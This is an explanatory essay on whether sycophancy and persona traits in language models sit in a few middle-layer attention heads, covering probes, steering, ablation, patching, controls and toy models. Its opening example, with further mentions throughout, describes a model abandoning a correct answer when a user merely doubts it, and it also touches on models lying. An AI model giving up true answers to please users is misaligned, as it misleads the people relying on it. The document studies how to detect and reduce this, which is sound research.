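# Are behavioural traits of language models located in a few middle-layer attention heads?

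## Attention heads, the residual stream and what "located" can mean

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans. The model correctly answers humans, since about 65 million years separate the T-Rex from humans and a longer gap separates it from the Stegosaurus. The user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The model then apologises and changes its answer to the Stegosaurus.

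The objection contains no argument and no rival answer, yet the model's second answer differs from its first. One can ask where in the network's computation, between the objection and the second answer, the change occurred.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, have asked this about several traits. By a trait they mean a behavioural tendency that a stated test measures. For the dinosaur exchange, the test measures the share of initially correct answers that turn wrong after the objection. For a persona, such as a humorous or malicious one, the measure can be a score from 0 to 100 that a second language model gives the replies. Some researchers report that a handful of components called attention heads, in the network's middle layers, account for such traits. Others find the same traits spread over many heads.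 The disagreement is partly about experiments and partly about what people mean when they write that a trait is located in a head.

### Inside a transformer layer

Almost all current chat models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that appears often in this literature, has 32. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by a matrix to give every possible next token a score, uses the scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A retraction therefore depends on the scores at the position just before the new answer.

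Each layer adds its output to a token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier components. Layers pass information to later layers through the stream, which does no processing of its own. What one component adds stays there unless a later one cancels it.

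A layer has two parts, which write in turn. Leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation, the rule is:

h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the feed-forward part, and it works on each token's vector separately. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel, and a head can draw on other tokens. It does so in four steps:

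1. The head multiplies every token's stream vector by a matrix of its own to get a "value" vector v, the material that it may copy.
2. It compares a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each token up to and including the current one. The comparison is a dot product, which the head scales and turns into positive weights a that sum to one.
3. It takes the weighted sum of the values, o = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ.
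4. It multiplies o by an output matrix and adds the result to the current token's stream.

Steps 1 and 4 determine what information the head copies and in what form it arrives, while step 2 determines where that information comes from. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, and describe a head's basic action as moving information from one token's stream to another's.

An MLP cannot move information between tokens. In the dinosaur exchange, the user's doubt comes several tokens before the second answer begins. The MLPs at that point take only their own token's vector as input, so the doubt can influence them only if some head brings it forward. Genadi and colleagues use this difference to explain why heads should be a good place to intervene on sycophancy, and *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for persona. This is a sound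 argument that attention is on the path from objection to retraction, but it gives no reason to expect that only a few heads are involved or that they are in the middle layers. It also leaves open that MLPs at the last token do most of the computation that turns "the user objects" into "change the answer".

### The sum over heads

Textbooks usually present an attention layer as one operation. The layer stacks the outputs of its n heads end to end into one long vector and multiplies that vector by one large output matrix W. But W can be cut into n horizontal slices, one for each head, and then the multiplication falls apart into a sum:

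[o₁, o₂, …, oₙ] W = o₁W₁ + o₂W₂ + … + oₙWₙ

For example, suppose two heads each output a single number, 3 and 2, and the matrix has rows (1, 0) and (4, 1). Multiplying the stacked vector (3, 2) by the matrix gives (11, 2). The first head contributes 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0) and the second contributes 2 × (4, 1) = (8, 2), which add up to the same (11, 2).

All head-level analysis depends on this identity. Because it is exact, a researcher can delete one head's term, replace it with the term from another conversation, or push it in some direction without changing the output of any other head in that layer. In the toy example, deleting the second head leaves (3, 0). The identity also lets researchers put a number on "a few heads". The models in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) range from 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B to 5,120 in models with 70 billion or more parameters; Llama-3.1-8B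 has 1,024.

The identity covers only what the heads write to the stream, not what the rest of the network does with the sum. Later layers respond non-linearly to the whole stream. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, list several ways in which heads fail to act independently: they interact through the stream, normalisation couples them, and later components can compensate for a head that a researcher has removed. So although each head adds its own term to the sum, its effect on behaviour may depend on which other heads are active.

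In many current models, heads in the same layer also share keys and values. To save memory, Ainslie and colleagues proposed in *GQA* (2023) that a layer's heads be divided into groups, with the heads in each group sharing one set of keys and values. (Ordinary attention has one group per head, and with a single group all the heads share one set.) Izawa and colleagues call this grouped-query attention the predominant standard of recent years, and *HydraHead* (2026) describes current practice in the same way. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) gives counts for some models that handle both images and text. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 28 heads in a layer share 4 sets of keys and values, and in a model built on Llama 3, 32 heads share 8 sets.

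Heads in one group still have their own queries and their own slices of W, so deleting one head's output leaves the other heads' outputs in the group unchanged. Altering a shared key or value, however, affects the whole group. Two heads in a group that attend to the same words with the same weights compute the same o, because they average the same values. They differ only in where their slices of W write it. This sharing seems to make it easy for heads to duplicate a trait, but it does not show that any trait is duplicated this way.

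### Four claims in one word

"The trait is located in this head" can mean at least four things, and each has its own test.

"Located" can mean that the trait is readable from a head's output. A researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier, on that output and checks whether the probe predicts retraction in conversations it has not seen. If it does, the information is present in the head, but later components may not use it.

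Saying that a trait is "located" in a head can mean that one can steer the trait there by adding a multiple of some direction to the head's output while the model writes. If this works, it shows that the rest of the network responds to a change at that point. But the added vector may be larger than anything the head produces in ordinary use, or of a different kind.

The two remaining claims are about cause in a narrower sense. A component is necessary if the trait weakens when someone removes the component by setting its output to zero or to its average (ablation). It is sufficient if the trait appears when someone takes the component's activation from a conversation that shows the trait and inserts it into one that doesn't (patching). Patching resembles steering, since replacing one vector with another amounts to adding their difference, but the model itself produced the inserted activation.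 In a framework that Kadem and Zheng review, "sufficiency" instead means that removing the supposedly unimportant components does little harm.

An invented example with five heads shows how much the four can differ. Suppose a model retracts its answer whenever an MLP near the top reads an "objection" number of at least 1 and an "answer already given" number of at least 1 from the stream at the last token. We compare two conversations in which the model has already given an answer. The user objects in one and calmly says thanks in the other.

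- Heads A and B each add 1 to the objection number when the user objects, and 0 otherwise.
- Head C also registers the objection, but writes it along a direction that no later component reads.
- Head D adds 1 to the "answer already given" number in both conversations.
- Head E has an output slice that points along the objection direction, but its job is something else, and it adds 0 in both.

Steering, in the table, means pushing on a head's output in the calm conversation to produce a retraction.

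| Head | Can be read | Can be steered | Lost when removed | Appears when inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone (or B alone) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A and B together | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | no | no |
| D | no | no | yes | no |
| E | no | yes | no | no |

With A removed, B still supplies the 1 that the MLP needs, so the model still retracts. Someone who tested the heads only by removing them one at a time would therefore miss A and B and choose D, which isn't specific to objections. Someone who used only probes would treat C and A as equally important. Successful steering doesn't prove location either, because pushing on head E produces a retraction even though E plays no part in the model's ordinary retractions.

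Kadem and Zheng make the point about A and B in general terms. If two components do the same job, removing either one has a small effect, but removing both has a large one. The usual tests of importance go wrong because they rely on the assumption that removing one component has the same effect whether or not the other is there.

Real models show some of the same patterns. In Genadi and colleagues' experiments, the outputs of MLP layers predict sycophancy very well, but steering them works poorly, roughly as with head C. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found directions in the residual stream that behave like head A. Inserting them into a neutral run brings out sycophantic behaviour, but removing them from a sycophantic run changes little. They add that a trait can be compact and easy to read or steer even when the computation behind it is distributed over shared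 components.

Different heads may also handle different steps of a behaviour. A retraction involves at least taking in what the user said and producing an answer. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) distinguish heads that carry a user's stated opinion from heads that retrieve the answer. They also report that a bare "are you sure?", as in the dinosaur exchange, activates a largely different set of early heads, some of which appear to suppress the original answer. If that is right, a search for sycophancy heads can return different lists depending on how the user's pressure is worded and which step the test detects.

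### Three views

Published positions differ in their conclusions and in which of the four claims they rely on. "Middle" refers throughout to relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers in the model.

The first view is that a few middle-layer heads carry the trait. Genadi and colleagues argue this for sycophancy, based on probes and steering. Izawa and colleagues used steering and removal to trace persona to three heads in a single layer.

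The second view is that the trait is spread over many overlapping heads that can substitute for one another, so it does not depend on any small set of them. Jain and colleagues argue for this view on the grounds that removing heads did little damage and that different forms of sycophancy share many heads.

Pandey holds a third view, that one small set of heads carries a signal that a statement is wrong, and that the model uses this set both when it gives in to a user and when it lies. In models of about 70 billion parameters, inserting the set's activations still has its effect, but removing the set does not alter the behaviour as it does in smaller models.

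## How heads are ranked and how a ranking is tested

Each of the three views depends on a ranked list of heads. The lists are based on different texts and formulas, and changing either can change which heads rank highest.

### Contrast data

A ranking begins with two sets of texts, one with the trait and one without. The researcher runs the model on both, records every head's output and looks for heads whose output differs between the sets. Any other systematic difference between the sets, such as topic, length or wording, also affects the ranking.

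Genadi and colleagues keep the question, the correct first answer and the user's doubt the same, and vary only whether the model then retracts or stands firm. Topic therefore can't explain the difference between the replies, but wording could. In the pair they print, the retraction opens with "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", and the firm reply opens with "I understand your doubt, but actually". A classifier that detected only apologies would separate these two. In one of their steered replies, to a question about dinosaurs, the model still apologises but then repeats the correct answer, which is some reassurance that the method detects more than apologies. A safer data set would include apologies followed by the correct answer, and retractions with no apology.

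For personas, Izawa and colleagues vary the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. They write five pairs of prompts per trait, with one prompt in each pair asking for the trait and the other discouraging it, and combine them with 20 questions to get 200 replies. They average each head's output over the tokens of a reply. The questions match, but a humorous reply and a neutral one will differ in vocabulary and probably in length. These differences matter little for humour, where tone is the trait, but more for hallucination, which they also study. The instruction also stays in the context while the model writes, so a head that only copies the instruction forward can score as well as one that shapes the reply.

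Pandey uses a fixed template in which the user says "I believe the answer to 'q' is X. Am I correct?" X is wrong in one version and right in the other. Pandey records the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model replies, so an apology in the reply can't affect them. The top-ranked heads are therefore those that distinguish wrong users from right ones, whatever the model replies. Genadi and colleagues rank heads by whether they distinguish giving in from standing firm, and these may be different heads. Pandey's prompts for instructed lying are less well matched, since the dishonest version names a false answer and the honest version names none.

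### Scores computed from recorded activations

The cheapest scores need only the recorded outputs. The researcher runs the model once on each text and does the rest with arithmetic.

**Probe accuracy.** Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, set the pattern that Genadi and colleagues later followed. They wanted LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, to answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They turned the benchmark into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs with true or false labels and recorded each head's output o at the last token. For every head they then trained a logistic classifier,

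p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·o)),

on four fifths of the pairs. The head's score is the classifier's accuracy on the remaining fifth. Many heads stayed near the 50% that guessing gives, while the best one, in layer 14, reached 83.3%.

Li and colleagues settled on the 48 highest-scoring heads, out of 1,024, and pushed their outputs towards truthfulness while the model wrote. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised the benchmark score from 32.5% to 65.1%. (The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't win by always replying "I have no comment".)

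They also trained one classifier on the outputs of all heads together, and it reached 84.4% accuracy, about a point more than the best single head. This could mean that the best head holds nearly all the information a classifier can read, or that many heads hold copies of the same information. We can't tell which from probe accuracy alone.

When the two sets of texts are too easy to tell apart, many heads tie for the top score and the ranking can't separate them. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for controlling language models, describes a task on which 650 heads classified the validation examples perfectly. The method had to choose 48 of them, so the choice depended on how the code broke ties. Steering the chosen heads gave 0.0% accuracy on the task.

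Ranking heads by probe accuracy can even select heads where intervening makes the model worse. *COMPASS* (2026), a study of how to steer models towards correct answers in mathematics, applied Li and colleagues' method to the heads that best predicted correctness. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set fell from 40.8% to 23.6%. *COMPASS* instead chooses heads using the unembedding matrix, which converts a stream vector into scores for the next token, so that a head counts only if its contribution affects the output. A more powerful classifier does not solve this problem. When Genadi and colleagues used small neural networks as probes in Gemma-3, the probes flagged more heads as informative but gave worse directions for steering.

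A related score needs no labels. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of words for a concept, such as country names, each of which has a vector in the unembedding matrix. It ranks heads by the fraction of the variance in their output that a combination of those vectors can reproduce. In Mistral-7B, flipping the sign of the outputs of the top 32 heads for toxic words reduced the number of toxic replies on one of two benchmarks to 49% of its original level, compared with 95% for random heads. The method needs a trait with its own vocabulary, which toxicity has but sycophancy mostly lacks, apart from apologies, which a careful researcher wants to exclude.

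**Write norm.** A probe can succeed on a difference too small to matter to the rest of the model. Write norm asks about size instead. In the notation of the sum over heads, let Δoᵢ be head i's average output on texts with the trait minus its average on texts without it. Multiplying by the head's slice of the output matrix gives the difference that the head makes to the residual stream:

uᵢ = Δoᵢ Wᵢ

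The write norm is the length of this vector, ‖uᵢ‖. Pandey uses it even for the largest models because it needs no runs beyond those that produced the recordings.

Write norm ignores direction, so a head that writes a large difference in a direction no later component reads will still rank highly. Differences in scale between layers can also distort the ranking. In Gemma-3-27B, Pandey found that write norms in the first layer were about 100 times those elsewhere, which swamped the ranking. Pandey also compared write norm with single-head patching, described below, in three models of up to 8 billion parameters. The correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, so write norm accounts for between about a sixth and a little over a third of the variation in measured effect, which is enough to shortlist heads but not to support a claim about any one head.

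**Head contribution score.** Izawa and colleagues take direction into account. They add up the differences that all heads in a layer make, U = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, and score each head by its dot product with that total:

sᵢ = uᵢ · U

A head scores highly if it writes a large difference that points the same way as the layer's total. The scores in a layer add up to U·U, the squared length of the total, so dividing a head's score by U·U gives its share. Suppose three heads write (3, 0), (2, 1) and (−1, 0). The total is (4, 1) and its squared length is 17. The scores are 12, 9 and −4, which add up to 17. The last head's share is negative because its difference points against the total.

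This makes the score a natural measure of concentration within a layer, but it can't compare heads in different layers, because each layer has its own total. A head with a modest share of a large total may matter more than one with most of a small total. Izawa and colleagues therefore choose the layer before the heads. They look for the depth at which the persona's direction in the stream turns sharply and then settles, and confirm the choice by steering each layer in turn. Ranking heads in only one layer would produce a handful of top heads whether or not other layers also produced the trait. They also test heads in several more layers by removing them.

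Like write norm, the score leaves out what later components do with a head's output.

### Scores computed from interventions

The other family of scores comes from changing something in the model and measuring the result. The measure, m below, is often a logit difference, which is the model's score for an agreeing token minus its score for a disagreeing one.

**Activation patching.** As a score, patching works one head at a time. The researcher inserts a head's output from a source conversation into a run on a base conversation, and the score is the fraction of the gap in m that this closes:

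effect = (m_patched − m_base) / (m_source − m_base)

If the logit difference is −2 in the base, 6 in the source and 0 after patching, the head closes a quarter of the gap. Pandey tests for repair by inserting each head's activations from a correct-answer conversation into a wrong-answer one.

Repeating this for every head takes a lot of compute. Pandey used 150 pairs of conversations for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, so the sweep requires 153,600 patched runs. For models of 32 billion parameters or more, Pandey skipped the sweep, which would take more than 50 GPU-hours per model by one of the paper's estimates and more than 100 by another. Pandey instead patched a preselected set of heads all at once, which can show that the set matters but not which heads in it are responsible.

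**Path patching.** A patched head can affect the answer directly or by changing what later heads and MLPs do. Path patching separates these routes. The researcher changes an early head's output only in the input to one chosen later component, such as a later head or the unembedding, and holds the other routes at their original values. This gives a score for each connection tested rather than for each head. The number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. Even Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads in 26 layers of 8, has 20,800 pairs in which one head could feed into another in a later layer. On Llama-3.3-70B, Pandey could feasibly test only the direct routes from heads to the unembedding.

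**The gradient approximation.** Attribution patching estimates all the single-head patches at once. It uses the gradient, the rate at which m changes as one nudges a head's output:

effect ≈ (o_source − o_base) · ∂m/∂o

One run on each conversation and one backward pass give the estimates for all heads. The estimates would be exact if the model's response to the change were linear. They can be badly wrong where the response is curved or flat, and redundant heads can make it flat.

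**Random subsets and sparse regression.** One way to find the heads a behaviour depends on is to remove each one in turn and measure the damage, which takes 1,024 evaluations for Llama-3.1-8B. A greedy search, which removes the most damaging head and repeats the process until it has five, takes 5,120. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to 100 to 300 evaluations.

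They borrow from signal processing, where compressed sensing reconstructs a signal that is mostly zero from a small number of measurements. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a random subset of heads and set their outputs to zero.
2. Record the model's accuracy y on the task.
3. Repeat M times, while making sure that each head is absent about equally often.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts accuracy from the list of missing heads, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero.

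The fit, known as the Lasso, minimises

(1/2M) ‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ‖x‖₁

where Φ is a table of ones and zeros that records which heads were missing in each evaluation, β₀ is the baseline and xⱼ is the estimated effect of removing head j. The heads with the most negative coefficients are the important ones. In theory the number of evaluations should grow like k log(N/k), where k is the number of heads that matter and N the number of heads in the model. For 5 heads out of 1,024 that is about 27, times some constant.

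Bair and colleagues tested this mainly on capabilities, and the closest they came to a social trait was swearing. Removing the top five heads for school mathematics from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its mathematics accuracy by an average of 40.6 percentage points over three random seeds. In the run they compared with greedy search, the drop was 48.4 points, against 55.4 for greedy search. Accuracy on general benchmarks barely changed.

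Which heads belong on the list is less certain than the total damage from removing them. With 100 evaluations, the method recovered on average a third of the top five heads from the one-at-a-time search, and with 300 a little over half. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads cause most of the damage (removing just those two lowers the score by 35 points), so the other heads on either list hardly matter. This explanation is reasonable, and it implies that being fourth or fifth on such a list is weak evidence that a head is important.

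The method assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up, so it treats interactions between heads as noise. This seems harmless for mathematics, where Bair and colleagues' method did about as well as ProxySPEX, which models interactions, while using fewer evaluations and searching more widely. Whether effects also add up for sycophancy or persona is part of the dispute.

### Two heads that back each other up

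A small invented model shows what this does to the scores. It has four heads, P, Q, R and S. P and Q are like A and B in the five-head example: each writes 1 along an objection direction when a user objects, but a later MLP treats any total above 1 as 1. R adds a little to the tendency to retract by a separate route, and S does nothing relevant. The share of correct answers that the model retracts is

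rate = 10% + 60% × min(1, p + q) + 10% × r

where p, q and r are 1 if the head is active and 0 if not. With everything in place the rate is 80%. Removing heads gives the following:

| Heads removed | Retraction rate | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 0 |
| P | 80% | 0 |
| Q | 80% | 0 |
| R | 70% | 10 |
| S | 80% | 0 |
| P and R | 70% | 10 |
| Q and R | 70% | 10 |
| P and S, or Q and S | 80% | 0 |
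| R and S | 70% | 10 |
| P and Q | 20% | 60 |

Someone who removes one head at a time finds only R, and P and Q look exactly like S.

Testing every pair works for four heads, but 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs, and if three heads can replace one another, one must search about 178 million triples. Greedy search doesn't help much either. After it has removed R, removing any one remaining head has no effect, so the search must pick P or Q by chance before it can detect the other's effect.

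Inserting activations works better here. In a calm conversation the rate is 10%, and inserting P's output from the conversation with the objection raises it to 70%. Inserting Q's output does the same, so patching into the calm run finds both heads. The result of the gradient approximation depends on the starting run. In the calm run, a small change to P changes the rate immediately. In the run with the objection, p + q is already 2, well into the flat part of the response, so the gradient for both heads is zero.

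Removing random subsets of heads can also find the pair, if the subsets are large enough. Suppose each head is removed independently with probability f. Removing P matters only when Q is also removed, so the linear fit gives P an average drop of 60f points, while R's drop is 10 whatever the value of f. P and Q therefore get 30 points each and rank above R when half the heads are removed, but get only 6 each and rank below R when a tenth are removed. The Lasso penalty shrinks these numbers but keeps their order. However, a real model may produce gibberish with half its heads removed, so a researcher can't simply increase f.

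Another approach is to score sets of heads from the start. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selects compact sets in Pythia-410M, a small research model, by their joint effect, and requires each set to score well both when removed and when patched in either direction. In the invented model, such a rule would select P and Q.

### Removing, replacing and adding

Once a researcher has a list, the standard check is to remove the heads on it, which has to be done before the attention layer's output matrix mixes the heads together. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a slice of the layer's output after this mixing, when the slice no longer belongs to any one head. In the earlier two-head example, where the layer output is (11, 2), removing the second head properly leaves (3, 0), while zeroing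 the second slot of the output leaves (11, 0). In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the faulty scores had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no head in common.

Removing a head correctly still requires choosing what to put in place of its output. Zero is simple, but as Huang points out, the head never output exactly zero during training, and the damage may come partly from that unfamiliar value. Mean ablation instead uses the head's average output over many texts. Head D in the five-head example wrote 1 whether or not the user objected, so its average is also 1. Mean ablation therefore changes nothing and D drops off the list, which is usually the desired result when studying a trait.

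Mean ablation can leave part of a head's signal in place, so a weak result is weaker evidence of irrelevance than it looks. For example, a head that writes 1 when the user objects and 0 otherwise averages 0.5 over a balanced set of texts. Replacing its output with that average preserves half the signal, which may still be enough to cross a downstream threshold. The audits in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* also show that results depend on the choice of replacement.

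A researcher can also remove a direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. With d as a direction of length one, the operation is

h′ = h − (h·d) d

which subtracts the part of h that lies along d. Pandey calls this projection ablation and applies it to the residual stream. There it takes out everything that any head or MLP has written along d, not only what the listed heads wrote. If behaviour changes, the direction matters. The result doesn't by itself single out the heads, and one needs head-level patching to make that connection.

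Steering adds instead of removing. The formula that Genadi and colleagues use, which follows Li and colleagues, is

h_steered = h + α · σ · w/‖w‖

Here w is the direction, and dividing it by its length ‖w‖ gives it length one. σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, so α is the size of the push in standard deviations. The sign of α determines whether the trait grows or shrinks. Li and colleagues chose α = 15, which pushes a head's output far beyond its normal range.

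The direction can come from the probe's weights or from the difference between the average activations of the two sets. Li and colleagues compared the two on LLaMA-7B, tuning the strength separately for each. The difference in averages raised the truthfulness score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probe's weights raised it only to 34.8%, so the direction that best separates the two sets was not the best one for steering. Steering all heads instead of a selection gave 35.4%. But as with head E in the five-head example, successfully steering a head doesn't show that the model computes the trait there.

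The outcome measure can hide an effect of any of these operations. In Huang's tests, GPT-2 small got 0.0% of arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% of a copying task right, so the probability it gave the correct answers could fall considerably before its answers changed. Sycophancy rates have the same problem. In Pandey's tests, Qwen3-8B agreed with the user 100% of the time at the start, and still did when Pandey removed the sycophancy direction or averaged out the heads, although patching the same heads shifted the logit difference. Huang recommends measuring the log-probability of the expected answer, which still changes when accuracy is near 0% or 100%.

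### Controls

Removing 30 heads from a model does some damage whichever 30 they are. The basic control is therefore to remove the same number of random heads many times and count how often this does as much harm as removing the chosen ones. Basile et al. and Huang use a stricter control, drawing the random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones and excluding the chosen ones. Removing Huang's top five heads for the copying task lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412. The average drop was 0.029 for random sets and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers, and none of 1,000 draws of random heads lowered it as much as the chosen five.

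Random heads may still be too weak a control, because many heads write very little. Pandey adds a control using heads whose output matrices have the same norm as those of the chosen heads. In Mistral-7B, zeroing the chosen heads shifted the logit difference by 0.45, compared with 0.01 for random heads and 0.31 for norm-matched heads. The effect was 45 times that of random heads but only about 1.5 times that of norm-matched heads. The gap between chosen and norm-matched heads stayed wide in other models. In Gemma-2-2B, the chosen heads had more than six times the effect of the norm-matched ones.

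The counterpart for steering is to push the same heads along a random direction. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a random direction reached 31.2%, barely above the 30.5% baseline, so the gain from their truthful direction was not a side effect of disturbing the model. In Genadi and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, however, random pushes to attention heads lowered the sycophancy rate from 51.7% to 42.7%, so a steering result on that model should be compared with 42.7%.

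A control task helps avoid mistaking heads that matter to everything for heads specific to one behaviour. Bair and colleagues found a few heads that matter to everything in the first two layers of several models. Without one of them, Llama-3.1-8B lost 81 points in mathematics and 38 on general benchmarks, and often repeated a single sentence. A model in that state may well stop agreeing with its users, but that would not show that the head is specific to sycophancy. Huang's five copying heads are important, but they did not clearly pass this test and may not be specific to copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by somewhat more than random heads would give (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

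The last precaution is to choose heads on one set of texts and test them on another. With a thousand candidates, some will look good by chance. Suppose 1,024 probes with no predictive power are each tested on 100 balanced examples. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the highest will be around 66%. With the roughly 1,200 validation pairs that Li and colleagues had, the highest score expected by chance is only about 55%, far below their 83.3%. They also evaluated steering on questions that they had not used to find the directions.

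A test on new questions can still share features with the data used to rank the heads. Izawa and colleagues test on 20 new questions but apparently combine them with the same pairs of system prompts, so a head that responds to the wording of those prompts would pass. For sycophancy, researchers could avoid this problem by finding the heads with "are you sure?" and testing them with an objection phrased another way.

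### Putting a number on concentration

Any ranking of heads will put some at the top, even if the trait is spread evenly over a thousand heads. Showing that a trait is concentrated therefore requires measuring how much of the effect the top heads account for.

One measure is the smallest number of heads that produces a given share of the effect. Pandey removes all attention heads, restores them in order of rank and records how many it takes to bring back 80% of the original sycophancy rate. One can also remove heads from the intact model and count how many it takes to lose 80% of the effect. In the four-head model, the heads raise the rate from 10% to 80%, a gain of 70 points. Restoring P alone recovers 60 of those points, so one head is enough, but losing as much requires removing both P and Q. If any one of ten heads could produce the effect alone, restoring it would take one head and removing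 it would take all ten. Both counts would be correct, although the first would suggest that the trait sits in a single head and the second that it is spread over ten. A large gap between the two counts is a sign of redundancy.

The restoring count also becomes unreliable when the trait is rare. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, agreed with wrong users only 1% of the time in Pandey's test. Restoring 80% of that rate means reaching 0.8%, but restoring a single head raised it to 41%. Pandey therefore recommends reporting the change in the rate itself alongside the ratio.

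Another common number is the overlap between two top-K lists, for example the top heads for sycophancy and the top heads for lying. If both lists contain K of the model's N heads and have nothing to do with each other, each head on one list has a K/N chance of being on the other, so the expected overlap is

K × K/N = K²/N

Pandey sets K to the square root of N, rounded up, which makes the overlap expected by chance about one head. For Llama-3.1-8B, K is 32 and the expected overlap is exactly 1, so an overlap of 16 would be 16 times chance and half the list. The fraction of the list is better for comparing models, because the largest possible multiple of chance grows with the number of heads. K also covers a smaller share of the heads in larger models, falling from 7% in Gemma-2-2B to 1.4% in a model with 5,120 heads.

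Overlap measures whether two traits share their top heads, which they could do even if both were spread widely. Beating chance is also easy, because any two lists will overlap more than K²/N if important heads cluster in certain layers. Pandey allows for this by shuffling heads only within their layers and checking that the observed overlap is still unusual. Even so, contrasts that should be irrelevant, such as positive against negative sentiment, overlapped with the sycophancy list at 4 to 7 times chance. Some heads respond strongly to almost any difference between texts, so two traits with no special connection should overlap at roughly five times chance.

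## The case for a few heads: sycophancy

The best evidence that a few middle-layer heads carry sycophancy comes from two small open models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Genadi and colleagues trained probes throughout both models, shifted activations along the directions the probes found, and counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer. Shifting the activations of selected heads reduced the count in both models, while shifting those of the MLPs or the residual stream had little or no effect beyond that of a random shift.

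### Measuring retractions

The model answers TruthfulQA questions in its own words, both before and after the user expresses doubt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o grades both answers against a list of accepted ones. Without steering, Gemma kept a correct answer on 31% of the questions and abandoned one on 21%. Its sycophancy rate, the share of initially correct answers that it abandoned, is therefore 21 / (31 + 21), or about 40%. It was wrong both times on another 36%, and on the remaining 11% it replaced a wrong answer with a right one. A model that never changed its answers would have a sycophancy rate of zero but would make none of these corrections.

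The measure counts any correct first answer as knowledge. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) keeps only questions that the model reliably gets right without pressure, by a large margin over the alternatives and under several wordings. Without that filter, some of the answers Gemma retracts may be lucky guesses, and a head that tracks the model's uncertainty could be mistaken for a sycophancy head.

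### What the probes read

In Gemma, which has 34 layers, probes on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and probes on the MLP outputs reached 97.3% at around layer 10. These peaks are at relative depths of about 0.44 and 0.29. When Genadi and colleagues probed heads one at a time, only a small subset scored highly, mostly in the middle layers. Llama's heads were even more selective.

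They conclude that heads act as a bottleneck for the signal. But some of the contrast is expected from the difference in size. A head in Gemma-3-4B outputs 256 numbers, while the residual stream has 2,560 and holds the sum of the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. The abstract of the published version describes the signal as "most linearly accessible" in attention activations, but probes on the residual stream already reach 99.6%, so a head could hardly do better. The probes support the narrower claim that few individual heads carry a readable signal, and the argument for heads over other sites has to come from steering.

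The paper doesn't state at which token it recorded the activations, but they must have come from the model's second reply. The conversations in a pair differ only in that reply, and activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so no probe could beat 50% at the end of the prompt. The probes may therefore be detecting the wording of a decision that the model has already made. Accuracy was high even in the early layers, which have done little processing beyond the words themselves, and this also suggests that the probes detect wording.

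The steered replies give the probe more support. Genadi and colleagues print five, including the apologetic but correct one about dinosaurs mentioned earlier. All five still begin by conceding that the user was right to ask, and three apologise. If the direction had mostly captured apologetic wording, steering against it should have removed these openings, but it changed the factual claims instead. The unsteered model claims that people used iron maidens in the 18th and 19th centuries, mostly in the United States, to punish petty crimes. After steering, it correctly calls them largely a 19th-century invention. Steering doesn't always make the answers more accurate. The steered model also says that most Greek and Roman statues kept a whitish, natural appearance, which is further from the truth than the muted colours in its unsteered answer. Five examples can't settle the matter, but they make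 it unlikely that the direction is only about apologies.

### Steering heads, MLPs and the residual stream

Genadi and colleagues steered the k heads with the most accurate probes, pushing each along its own probe's direction with strength α, as in the formula given earlier. They tried a grid of values for k and α. In Gemma, stronger negative pushes generally lowered the sycophancy rate and made the second answer more accurate, while the first answer's accuracy stayed roughly level. Positive pushes generally raised the sycophancy rate. Larger pushes in either direction moved the model's output further from its usual distribution.

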